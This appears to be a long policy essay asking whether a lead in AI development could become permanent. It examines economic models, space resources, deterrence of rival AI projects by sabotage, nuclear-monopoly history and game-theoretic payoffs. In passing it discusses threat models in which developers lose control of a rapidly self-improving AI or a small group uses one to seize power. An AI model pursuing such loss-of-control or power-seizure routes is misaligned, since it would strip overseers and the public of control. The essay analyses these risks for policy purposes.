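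Kokotajlo's best argument is that a leader that expected a rival to have equally good AI in six months would look for ways to slow that rival down. He thinks it all too plausible that the leading company could persuade its government to merge the country's computing power into a single project to beat China, with fine print that puts the company's managers and AI in charge. The leader would then have its rivals' chips without having to out-research them. Davidson said the strongest argument on Kokotajlo's side is that the leader could prevent others from developing such AI, for example by sabotage.

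### Claiming the solar system

Davidson argues that a leader could make its advantage permanent by taking the solar energy that misses the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Suppose a country produces 90% of the world's output because it is ahead in technology. Once technology reached its limits, the others would catch up and the country would lose its lead. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the others would still have only a ninth as much energy and material, even with equal technology.

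In this example the country takes resources in space in proportion to its share of output, so they don't make it more dominant. They would do so only if the first to arrive could take more than its share, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first company to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun, would have a large advantage. The company could mine asteroids for material, build panels from it, and use their power to mine more. The essay estimates that after four years, it would have about 80 times its original panel area. If it had initially spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it.

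A rival government could afford $40 billion, and AI companies already spend sums like that. The essay argues more convincingly that the rival might not be able to build and launch that many panels in time. But the rival faces this problem only because it waited four years. Growing 80-fold in four years means growing about threefold each year, so a six-month head start would put the leader ahead by a factor of only 1.7. One commenter argued that nobody with the technology would wait even a year, since everyone would be racing to grow. The author suggests that the first company could pass its swarm off as ordinary asteroid mining, but is only about 20% sure this would work and doubts it would work for long.

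The essay also suggests that a company could put its panels closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. Rivals would respond by moving closer still, until the heat became too much. Whoever had the best design at that point might win everything, but that might not be the company that started first.

The bigger difficulty is time, since the essay's author expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years to build. In the published plan that the essay draws on, collecting the material takes 31 years, and 99% of it arrives in the last four. A leader six months ahead in software would have to stay ahead on Earth for years before it could control the Sun's energy. The technology is also at an early stage. According to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, even data centers in Earth orbit depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket bringing launch costs down to around $100 a kilogram. In a comment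 on the essay, Davidson guessed that there was room for so much growth on Earth that someone might become dominant before space mattered.

A leader might try to stop others from leaving Earth by filling nearby space with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* finds that even a fairly severe chain of accidental collisions would make launches only negligibly more expensive, leaving aside the cost of the cargo. Shooting at large satellites to start such a chain could raise costs and close some routes for a while, but probably wouldn't block departure, which would take vastly more debris. *Could space debris block access to outer space*, by the same author, says that deliberate debris first looked like a very big deal but now seems much less important.

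International law forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it protects what they build there. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars any country from appropriating the Moon by sovereignty, use or occupation, while other articles let countries build stations, keep control of them, and expect others to avoid harmful interference (Nelson and Schuman, *Return to the Moon*, 2026). A country that puts a base on the best site can therefore occupy it without owning it. Nobody knows how long it could stay before this counted as appropriation, but the Apollo landers have been on the Moon for more than fifty years.

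The United States plans to put a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030, near the south pole, where there may be ice. Sean Duffy, then the acting head of NASA, said in August 2025, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Nelson and Schuman point out that NASA's formal directive contains no such claim, but they worry that talk like this could lead other countries to give up on the treaty. Being first already matters there, but the advantage is a good spot for a base, which is far short of a permanent lead over everyone else. However, the same rules would protect a country that occupied thousands of good spots.

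### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's equation gives the bigger economy an advantage but doesn't include AI separately. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing blocs and does include AI separately. It uses "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself, so that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

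The model follows the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely their economies use it (*z*) and in hardware to run it on (*h*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The leader also gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, after which the outside advantage fades and the gaps develop by themselves. As long as there is enough hardware, they follow

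$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The number *λx* measures how a lead in technology changes on its own. If it is negative, the lead shrinks as the follower copies and catches up. If it is positive, the lead grows because better AI helps the leader improve faster, as in an intelligence explosion. *λz* measures how a lead in use fades as the follower adopts the technology. The other two numbers connect these leads. *β* measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely, and *ρ* measures how much improving the AI widens its use.

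The gaps close if two conditions hold:

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \qquad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

The first condition means that, taken together, the gaps tend to shrink when left to themselves. The second means that this shrinking is stronger than the boost each gap gives the other. Sytsma gives sample values for several imagined futures, two of which illustrate the conditions. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and the technology spreads quickly. In the "development flywheel", technology spreads almost as quickly, but using AI improves it a great deal, which leads to more use.

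| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| *λx* and *λz* | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| *β* | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| *ρ* | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| *λx* + *λz* | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| *λxλz* | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| *βρ* | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Outcome | Both conditions hold and the gaps close | The second condition fails and the gaps grow |

In the scaling wall case, even the slowest-fading part of the lead halves about every four years. In the flywheel case, the gaps roughly double each year. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling one squares the ratio between the leader and its rival. A leader that starts 20% ahead in both quality and use would be 44% ahead after one year. Its lead in each would then be a factor of about 2 after two years, 4 after three, 18 after four and more than 300 after five.

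In practice the leader would run short of hardware long before that, because its use of AI would grow faster than its supply of chips. Sytsma includes this. When hardware is the limit, the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run, and the gap in hardware follows

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

where *y* is the gap in income, *μ* is how much extra income goes into hardware, and *λh* is how quickly a lead in hardware fades. With the flywheel's sample values (*μ* is 0.1 and *λh* is −0.2), the gaps still grow, but they take about four and a half years to double instead of one.

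The shortage slows the leader down but also protects it. The leader earns more, buys more chips, runs more AI and learns more, which raises its earnings again, while the follower can't afford to do the same. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. It can work even when AI methods spread freely, so it is the part of the model most relevant if software gains have run out.

#### What the simulations found

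Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from chosen ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. In about 21% of the runs, the two blocs converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the other 28%, the blocs were diverging but had not reached that ratio. Sytsma reports in a footnote that in this last group, the leader's income after 20 years was on average about 30% higher than the follower's. Few people would call that dominance, though by the model's definition these leaders have a decisive economic advantage.

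A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected whether the blocs converged. When investment responded quickly to profits, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. About 20% converged in both cases. Under these assumptions, the strength of the feedback matters more than who was ahead at the start or by how much.

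Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive *λx*, which means AI was improving itself. Nearly all of the other 82 reached it through the hardware moat. In a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma writes that the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it, though a few runs took only three years.

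Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. The tougher one, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. At its strongest, it prevented a 100-fold gap in only 11.5% of the runs with self-improving technology, but in 92.8% of the runs without it. The milder one, keeping the leader's AI out of other markets, prevented that gap in 0.8% and 19.3% of the runs, respectively. Weak policies that started early tended to work better than strong ones that started late.

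### What the model's results depend on

Most of the divergence comes from the range Sytsma chose for *λx*, −0.30 to 0.50. Every value in it is equally likely, so about 62% of the runs have a positive *λx*, meaning technology that improves itself. All of those runs diverge, because *λz* is always negative here, and a positive *λx* then violates both the second condition and its version for scarce hardware. The choice of range therefore guarantees that at least about 62% of runs diverge. Close to 80% of the runs with a positive *λx* reached a 100-fold gap. Among those with a negative *λx*, about 5% did, and more than half converged. If Sytsma had stopped the range at zero, most of the runs would have converged.

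The 96% figure means that when this model produces an enormous gap, self-improvement is usually the reason. It doesn't mean that AI has a 96% chance of producing an explosion, or even that an explosion is likely. Knowing which half of the range applies would require measuring how AI speeds up research and how quickly rivals copy, and the measurements so far don't settle the question. Sytsma says that the results aren't forecasts and that a decisive economic advantage isn't inevitable.

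The upper end of the range has a shakier basis than the lower end. For the lower end, Sytsma used studies of how quickly research loses its value, which put the loss at about 15% a year. For the upper end, he started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automated research might make software improve three to six times as fast. He took a speed-up of four, assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and assumed that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. This gives

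$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4 - 1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

where 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of software efficiency on the logarithmic scale. He rounds the result down to 0.5.

The two assumed fractions are guesses, and the result seems to belong in a different part of the equation. A leader whose software improves four times as fast as its rival's gains a fixed amount on the logarithmic scale each year. But *λx* multiplies the size of the gap, so a value of 0.5 makes the yearly gain grow with the gap. If the gain were fixed and followers copied a constant share of the gap each year, the lead would level off, as it does in Gan's model.

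The difference becomes obvious after a few years. The next table leaves out every other feedback in the model and starts with a leader whose AI is 5% better.

| *λx* | The leader's technology after 20 years |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.2% better |
| 0 | 5% better |
| 0.1 | 43% better |
| 0.2 | 14 times as good |
| 0.3 | About 350 million times as good |
| 0.5 | Better by a factor with 467 digits |

The last figure is impossible, so *λx* can't stay at 0.5 for 20 years. It would have to fall as AI approached its limits, just as *r*, the returns to research, must eventually fall. The table also shows that a positive *λx* doesn't guarantee dominance on any timescale that matters. A follower that starts 5% behind and takes two decades to fall 43% behind has plenty of time to respond.

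Sytsma points to a related weakness in the report's eighth note. If the follower caught up faster the further behind it was, fewer cases would diverge, and in those that did, the gap would grow toward "a very large, but finite" size. That size depends on how strongly catch-up responds to the gap. If *λx* starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.1 for each unit the gap grows, the gap settles at 2, and the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's. If *λx* falls half as fast, the gap settles at 4, and the leader's technology is about 55 times as good. Nobody has measured how strongly catch-up responds, so "very large" is a guess. Even with self-improving AI, the follower might end up a stable distance behind.

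The model contains only ratios, so it also can't show how many months behind the follower is. Suppose two countries are on the same accelerating path, six months apart, and the logarithm of each one's technology grows exponentially. The gap between the logarithms then grows exponentially too, so the pair counts as diverging under Sytsma's conditions, although the follower is always six months behind. The model can show that a lead is becoming more valuable, but not that a follower can never reach the leader's current level.

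The report is inconsistent on this point. Its opening pages say that once these dynamics take hold, "falling behind becomes essentially permanent", but its conclusion says that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim that outcomes are absorbing or permanent". The conclusion fits the model better. Anyone who quotes the report to argue for a race should also quote the sentence from the conclusion.

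The model also leaves out things that would matter in a real contest. It has only two blocs, so nobody can form an alliance against the leader. It assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that AI always does what its operators want. Sytsma shows in an appendix that a decisive economic advantage is still possible if AI replaces human workers only partly, but he doesn't model a leader losing control of its AI.

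The results on denial need similar care. In the runs with self-improving technology, even the strongest denial lowers *λx* by only 0.06. A *λx* of 0.3, for example, falls to 0.24, and the gap keeps growing. Only about an eighth of the positive range lies below 0.06, so it isn't surprising that denial rarely works in these runs. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would work more often. The 92.8% figure for the other runs looks more encouraging, but it comes from only about 80 runs.

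A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would also probably struggle to cut off the leader's chips. Today the country restricting chip exports is the leader. A follower could do it if it controlled something the leader couldn't do without, as the Netherlands does through ASML. It would have to keep control of that supply and cut it off before the leader found a substitute.

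## Allow for what rivals would do before the lead matures

A follower can act before the leader is five times as rich. Rival governments can read the same forecasts, and a government that believes the first to build self-improving AI can never be caught has a strong reason to stop anyone else from getting there first. So the more rivals believe the claim, the less likely the leader is to get the undisturbed months it would need to make the claim true.

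A rough calculation shows how little belief it takes. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability *q* that the leader will end up dominating it for good, and counts that as a loss of *V*. It can attack the leader's AI project at a cost of *C*, and the attack has a chance *s* of working. Attacking is worthwhile if

$$s\,q\,V > C$$

If *V* is 100 and *s* is one half, a missile strike that would do the rival 20 units of harm, counting the likely retaliation, makes sense only if *q* is above 40%. A covert cyberattack that would do it 2 units of harm makes sense if *q* is above 4%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a fear far too weak to justify a war can still justify sabotage.

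The fear could prompt a rival to act even if it is mistaken. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A rival, he argues, might therefore attack to prevent a threat that was never technically possible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

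### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet test came the next month. Washington learned of it from radioactive particles that a weather plane had collected.

Spies shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though it still had to find uranium and build reactors itself.

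The American nuclear monopoly was also limited. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, and a team of several dozen men needed two days to assemble one. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 despite the monopoly.

Russell, von Neumann and others who wanted to strike or threaten the Soviet Union argued that the United States should act while it alone had atomic bombs. But in 1946, when that argument was strongest, the United States had only nine. By 1950 it had about 300, and the Soviet Union had tested its own. NSC 68, a secret policy paper written for President Truman that April, rejected preventive war. It estimated that an atomic attack wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also predicted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September,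 the Air Force suspended the head of the Air War College after he told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a country with a huge technological lead can decline to make it permanent, even when serious people urge it to. It is weaker evidence about AI. Very capable AI might speed up the building of factories and weapons, so a leader in AI might not be limited to the equivalent of nine bombs. Attacking rivals would also be far more dangerous now, because China and Russia have nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had none in 1946.

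Rivals also have more warning than they had of the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project was secret, and although Soviet spies had penetrated it, the Soviet Union was fighting Germany alongside the United States and was in no position to bomb Los Alamos. AI companies announce that they want to automate their own research, and satellites can photograph their data centers. A rival could interfere years before anyone had a monopoly.

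### Would a small gap give military dominance?

James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same collection, doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation. To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, a country would have to get a huge number of things right the first time, without ever rehearsing against the real target. The rival could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, move its weapons at random, or add decoys. Even if the leader built a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes.

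Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

This is the best reason to doubt that a short lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. It assumes that the rival can keep its weapons safe, and Fearon accepts that AI might weaken a country's defenses enough to set off a dangerous arms race. His argument is about invasion and coercion, so a leader could still outgrow its rivals without threatening their survival.

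*Against racing to AGI* doubts that a leader could dominate a rival whose AI is only slightly worse, for reasons that apply even without nuclear weapons. It draws on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity affected military power. On their view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics is progressing too slowly for AI to produce them quickly.

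The atomic stockpile is a good example of that. But an intelligence explosion could turn a gap of a few months into a huge difference in ability. The paper replies that such an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate. That is a reason to think a large gap is less likely to lead to dominance, but it doesn't show that the gap would stay small.

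### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a plan on the fear of a permanent leader. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while under MAIM rivals threaten to break the project before it succeeds.

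States could escalate in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, bombing data centers, and finally attacking targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. The clearest trigger is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want rivals to talk to each other, allow inspections, and put data centers in remote places where an attack would kill few civilians.

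*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents for sabotage: the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea still went on to build nuclear weapons. In all three cases the attackers were ahead in the technology, whereas MAIM needs a follower to be able to sabotage a leader whose AI may be better at defending computers.

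#### Could a rival see it coming?

The most serious objection is that governments would struggle to judge a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they would watch the things they can count, such as chips and data centers, and miss better algorithms. American officials said DeepSeek's R1 surprised them. A government might also mistakenly sabotage a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold worries most about a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike at the first sign of a breakthrough, and so strikes first.

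The trigger is hard to define. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the automation of AI research is increasing gradually, so a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The plan is also circular, because Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

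The faster the leader's software improves, the more the leader gains before others can respond. Suppose a government needs three months to notice a breakthrough, agree on a response and carry it out. If the software's efficiency doubles every six months, it improves 1.4-fold in that time. If it doubles every month, as Eth and Davidson guess it might immediately after full automation, it improves 8-fold.

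Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to interfere. Most estimates of an intelligence explosion fit that range better than one of days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a trigger can be vague and still deter. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. This argument is reasonable for attacks on a power grid, which are easy to notice, but it is weaker when the forbidden act happens on a company's own servers.

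#### Would sabotage work well enough?

MIRI thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training and could go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one data center, so an attack on today's largest computers wouldn't undo what researchers had learned.

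Sabotage could delay the leader long enough to prevent a permanent lead, even if the delay is too short to prevent superintelligence, which is what MIRI asks about. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and an attack sets it back eight months. The follower is now two months ahead and becomes the next target. Today's leads are weeks or months long, so even clumsy sabotage could wipe them out.

The delay an attack causes depends on how much research slows when a laboratory loses chips. If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, destroying half of a laboratory's chips would slow its research by only about 29%. Once AI did the research, the slowdown would probably be larger, because fewer chips would mean fewer AI workers as well as fewer experiments.

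Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry more resilient and to prepare defenses against whatever an enemy's AI makes possible. They think that a race driven by hopes of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage endangers the United States itself. The two plans conflict, since MAIM needs data centers to stay vulnerable. Vulnerable data centers tempt a nervous rival to attack early, but protecting them well may convince it that it must attack before the defenses are finished.

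Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a newer RAND strategy paper that lists five main uncertainties, including whether any single actor can get a decisive advantage and whether anyone can suppress a rival's AI program.

### The Manhattan Trap

American supporters of a race often call for a new Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the supporters' own assumptions count against such a project. It grants that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this, and then lists what follows.

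The first danger is war. If superintelligence would cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might judge a limited attack less risky than waiting. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to race without a serious risk of this:

- Rivals haven't realized how important superintelligence is. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to.
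- The project stays secret. They think this unlikely, given the buildings, electricity and people it would need.
- Rivals think they can win. Then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time to spend on safety.

Spying makes things no easier. If rivals can steal the research, they keep up. If they can't, they have more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. Only an extremely rapid leap in ability would give a decisive advantage, because others could keep pace with gradual improvement. But developers would have the least time during a rapid leap to check that their methods of control still work, and an AI that could defeat the world's armies would be the worst one to lose control of. The third danger is that the few people who controlled such an AI would have the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

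#### If the takeoff is very fast or hidden

The argument about war depends on rivals having time to react, while the argument about the prize depends on a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that rivals would see a gradual winner coming. If the leap took a week and began without warning, rivals might understand how important superintelligence was without knowing that the leap was under way. The leader would then face less danger of attack during that week.

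Even a leader with a fast takeoff wouldn't entirely escape the danger of war, because rivals who expected one would have to act beforehand, on suspicion, perhaps while the data centers were still under construction. The leader couldn't plan on a fast takeoff either, since nobody knows in advance how fast it would be. A one-week takeoff weakens the case that racing leads to war, but the faster the takeoff, the greater the danger that the winner wouldn't control the AI it had built.

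A hidden takeoff is a bigger problem for the paper. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI, but in late 2026 the companies closest to automating AI research are commercial, and the same chips can serve customers one day and do research the next. Outsiders learned how fast OpenAI's use of AI coders was growing because OpenAI told them. Satellites can show that a data center exists and how much power it uses, but not what it is being used for.

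So hiding the takeoff, though not the buildings, seems more feasible than the paper allows. Such secrecy lowers the chance of a well-timed attack, and it also makes it harder to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, the solution Katzke and Futerman propose. Their conclusion that racing is self-defeating holds best when progress is fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage but slow enough for rivals to notice.

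### Whether to start when a rival might

People who favor racing tend to describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman say it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same. The first two rows come from *Against racing to AGI*, which starts with the view it opposes and then lowers the payoffs to account for the dangers of a race and doubts about whether the winner would dominate.

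| | Neither races | Only you race | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| *Against racing to AGI*, revised | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

*Against racing to AGI* says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in its revised payoff table. That is true only of strict dominance. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both have a payoff of 3. If the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and holding back has a payoff of 0. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. The paper's conclusion requires racing alone to be worse than mutual restraint. The paper does argue, outside the table, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

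Under the payoffs Katzke and Futerman assume, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the result depends on the low payoff for racing while the rival holds back. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the government would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

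#### Conitzer's game

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, derives the payoffs from the danger of the technology instead of choosing them directly. In his model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1 but also causes an expected damage *d* that falls equally on both players. In the first version the damage adds up, so two processes cause twice as much as one.

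| Expected damage | Neither starts | Only you start | Only the rival starts | Both start | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1/4, adds up | 0 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | Both start, and both gain |
| *d* = 3/4, adds up | 0 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 | Both start, and both lose |
| *d* = 3/2, adds up | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −2 | Neither starts |
| *d* = 3/2, doesn't add up | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | Each does what it expects the other to do |

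When damage adds up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *d*, whatever the other does. Both therefore start if *d* is below 1, but if *d* is above one half, they end up worse off than if neither had started. Only the range between one half and 1 is thus a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, starting hurts the player who does it, so no agreement is needed to prevent it.

The last row covers dangers that are as likely with one process as with two. For example, self-improving AI might either always cause human extinction or never cause it. If the rival has already started, a player who holds back faces the full danger and gets no benefit, so it may as well start too. If the rival holds back, the player does best to hold back as well. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors in a house that might be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other loses nothing more by doing the same.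 Both could end up lighting candles out of habit, after years of using ones too small to start a fire.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. At *d* = 3/2, holding back is the best reply to a rival who has started only if the second process adds more than two-thirds as much damage as the first. Otherwise the best reply is to start too, as in the flammable house.

In the last row, a player should hold back if it is more than 1/*d* sure that its rival will, which is 67% when *d* is 3/2. This makes it possible to see what the claim of a permanent lead does to the game. Add an extra loss *w* for a player whose rival starts alone and then dominates it. The player should now hold back only if the chance that the rival starts is below

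$$\frac{d-1}{d+w}$$

With *w* at 3.5, that chance must be below 10%, so the player has to be more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 67%. In the third row, holding back was the best choice whatever the rival did, but once *w* is above one half, starting becomes the best reply to a rival who starts. The belief that the first builder can never be caught can alone make a player start something it expects to do more harm than good.

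The game leaves out the option of attacking the other player, which becomes more attractive as *w* rises. It also treats the decision as a single press of a button, which Conitzer calls a convenient abstraction. If the transition to superintelligence comes in many steps, *w* is small at each step, and a country that falls behind on one can still recover. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that rivals could then rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threatening preventive attacks.

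## Combine the answers and report them without promising a prize

In Conitzer's game, *w* is the extra loss to a country whose rival starts alone and then dominates it. The value a government should give *w* depends on how likely the rival is to stay ahead for good. One worked example gives a rough estimate.

Suppose AI takes over AI research at an American company whose nearest Chinese rival is three months behind. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model now trails the best public American ones by about that much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a looser figure of "several months or more".

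### A three-month lead, worked through

The capability lead is again 2^(L/D), where *L* is the time lead and *D* is the doubling time of the amount of research AI does per chip. The table uses the recent doubling time of six months, Eth and Davidson's guess of one month for the period just after full automation, and a value in between. It also shows the capability lead if theft, imitation and departing staff cut the time lead to one month, and the lead in robots and factories that a three-month head start gives if they double once a year.

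| | Slow, continuous takeoff | Intermediate takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles every | 6 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Capability lead from three months | 1.41-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Capability lead if copying leaves one month | 1.12-fold | 1.41-fold | 2-fold |
| Lead in factories from three months | 1.19-fold | 1.19-fold | 1.19-fold |
| What being first buys | A somewhat better product, and the first sales of it | A few months of clearly better hacking, research and weapons design | Three months in which the leader might be able to disable its rival |

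In the slow case, a rival with 41% more chips gets as much research done as the leader. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, so in this case the difference in chips matters far more than the three-month lead. In the fast case, the rival would need eight times the leader's chips, which no country could buy in time.

Even in the fast case, the leader can't outgrow the rest of the world during a three-month lead. If a company's $1 trillion of robots and factories doubled every month, it would have only $8 trillion after three months, about a fiftieth of what everyone else has. A country with a quarter of the world's capital would have to double it every 1.9 months to own more than everyone else by the end of the three months. So a leader who wants to use that time to make its position permanent has to attack, sabotage or take over something,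 because it can't build enough.

Ability could also double faster than once a month. If it doubled every week, it would grow about 8,000-fold in three months, and the leader might finish its takeoff before the rival's began, as in Bostrom's fast scenario. That pace would be hard to keep up for thirteen weeks because training each new model takes time.

The next step is to estimate how likely the leader is to gain a permanent lead. The table shows two officials' answers. The numbers are invented, though the first row draws on Davidson and Houlden, who thought an intelligence explosion slightly more likely than not to compress more than three years of progress into one. Each answer assumes a yes to every question above it, so the numbers can be multiplied.

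| Once AI does the research | Calmer official | More worried official |
|---|---|---|
| Does ability double about every month? | 50% | 50% |
| Does the leader keep most of its three months despite copying? | 60% | 80% |
| Can it use them to get something its rival can't undo? | 20% | 40% |
| Do its rival and its own government fail to stop it? | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of a permanent lead | 3% | 11% |

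The third row is the hardest to judge, because nobody has tested what an eightfold advantage in AI can do to a nuclear-armed country in three months. But raising each of the last three answers to 90% would still give a combined probability of only 36%. Anyone who gives the fast case a 50% chance can't reasonably say that the first builder will probably be impossible to catch, let alone certainly.

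The table leaves out slower routes to dominance. For example, a bloc that produces more than half of the world's output could withhold its technology from other countries for years, and a three-month lead in AI would add little to that strategy.

These odds change what a government should do in Conitzer's game. If *w* is 3.5 and domination is certain once the rival starts alone, a player facing the kind of danger that doesn't add up must be more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the chance of domination is only 10%, the expected loss is 0.35 and the threshold falls to 73%, compared with 67% for a player with no fear of domination. In the version where the damage adds up, holding back is again the best choice whatever the rival does. A government might reasonably give a small chance of permanent subjugation more weight than a simple average does, but much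 of the pressure to race comes from treating a 10% chance as a certainty.

### The claim as a reason to race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The recommendation treats AGI as something that one country gets first, like the atomic bomb. Jacob Helberg, then a member of the commission, later became an Under Secretary of State.

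The comparison is older than the commission's report. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Transformer also describes how the idea reached the Biden administration. After ChatGPT's release, people in Washington policy circles came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever reached it first permanent dominance. The resulting strategy was to keep China from reaching AGI, mainly by restricting its supply of chips.

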